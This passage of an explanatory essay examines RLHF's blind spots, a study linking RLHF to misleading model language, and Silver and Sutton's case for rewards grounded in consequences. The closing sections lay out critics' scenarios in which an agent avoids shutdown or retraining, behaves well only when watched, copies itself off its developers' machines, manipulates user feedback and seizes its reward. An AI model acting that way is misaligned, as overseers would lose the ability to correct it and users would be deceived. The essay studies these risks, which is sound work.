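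If p is below two-thirds, hiding the error looks better to the person than showing it. At p = 0.1, the person values the hidden failure at −0.3, compared with −2 for the visible one. More comparisons won't correct this, because they make the reward model match the person's mistaken valuation more closely. As with the bridge's hidden payoff, the agent can't observe its true reward, but here it also receives a false reward that looks genuine. To correct the valuation, the person would have to inspect the installation, or at least become more suspicious of empty logs.

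*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF can increase both satisfaction and misleading language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a language model's responses, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression. The experiment compared a model before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would have increased or reduced the misleading language. If evaluators kept rewarding it, further rounds would probably preserve it.

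Wolf and colleagues' experiment can't detect this problem because it defines the gold model's score as the truth. The smaller gap in later rounds shows that the learned reward model's scores moved closer to the gold model's, but not whether a person would agree with the gold model.

### Judging by consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that people should judge an agent's actions only after seeing the results. They use "prejudgement" for ratings made without seeing the consequences, as when an expert rates a cake recipe that nobody has baked. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a better recipe that the expert underrates. They want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which measure what happened in the environment. These can include a person's rating of the cake, provided that person has tasted it.

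They describe an agent that learns continuously over months or years, so that new experience keeps correcting its world model. Its reward comes from a separate network, which combines measurements according to what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, these might be heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then changes how much weight the network gives each measurement. If the agent raises the step count by waking the user at four in the morning, the user complains, and sleep gets more weight.

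This extends self-correction from predictions to goals. The agent pursues an outcome whose learned reward is too high, the user dislikes the result, and that judgement changes the reward. This also helps with some errors that judges miss at first. A person may approve an installation with an empty log, but will notice when the software doesn't run the next day. Since the measurements supply most of the data, a small amount of human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

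Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people set goals for each other and change them when someone games the system. In their example, a paperclip-making agent's reward would change in response to signs of human concern, before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that learning from experience increases some safety risks, for instance by leaving people fewer opportunities to intervene. But real-world trials take time, which may limit how fast such agents improve.

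Critics in AI safety research accept much of this picture of future agents but think the plan for correcting their goals would fail once an agent can plan well enough to foresee the correction. They agree that developers can fix many faults by watching an agent misbehave and changing its reward, and that this will probably keep working for some time. Continuous learning also means that most situations are unfamiliar to the agent only the first time. But an agent that foresees correction and wants something its developers would object to would plan to avoid being switched off or retrained, because either could stop it from getting what it wants. It might behave well while anyone is watching, or copy itself to a computer that its developers don't control. A long record of successful corrections would then be weak evidence that the next one will work.

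They also doubt that user feedback can find a safe reward by adjusting the weights on heart rate, sleep and steps. A powerful agent could raise any combination of these by forcing the user to exercise and rest on a strict schedule. If every available combination can be exploited this way, choosing between them doesn't help. Adding user satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to influence what the user reports.

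If the agent plans to take control of its own reward, the correction comes too late, as it did for the robot in the ditch.

Silver and Sutton's best answer is that correction would begin long before an agent was that capable, while its mistakes were still small and easy to see. That would help if early corrections gave the agent goals that it kept as it became more capable. But the same feedback could instead teach it to avoid only the misbehaviour that people notice, and its behaviour until it became that capable would look the same in both cases. The experiments with iterated RLHF can't show which would happen, because none of their policies could prevent the next round of retraining.
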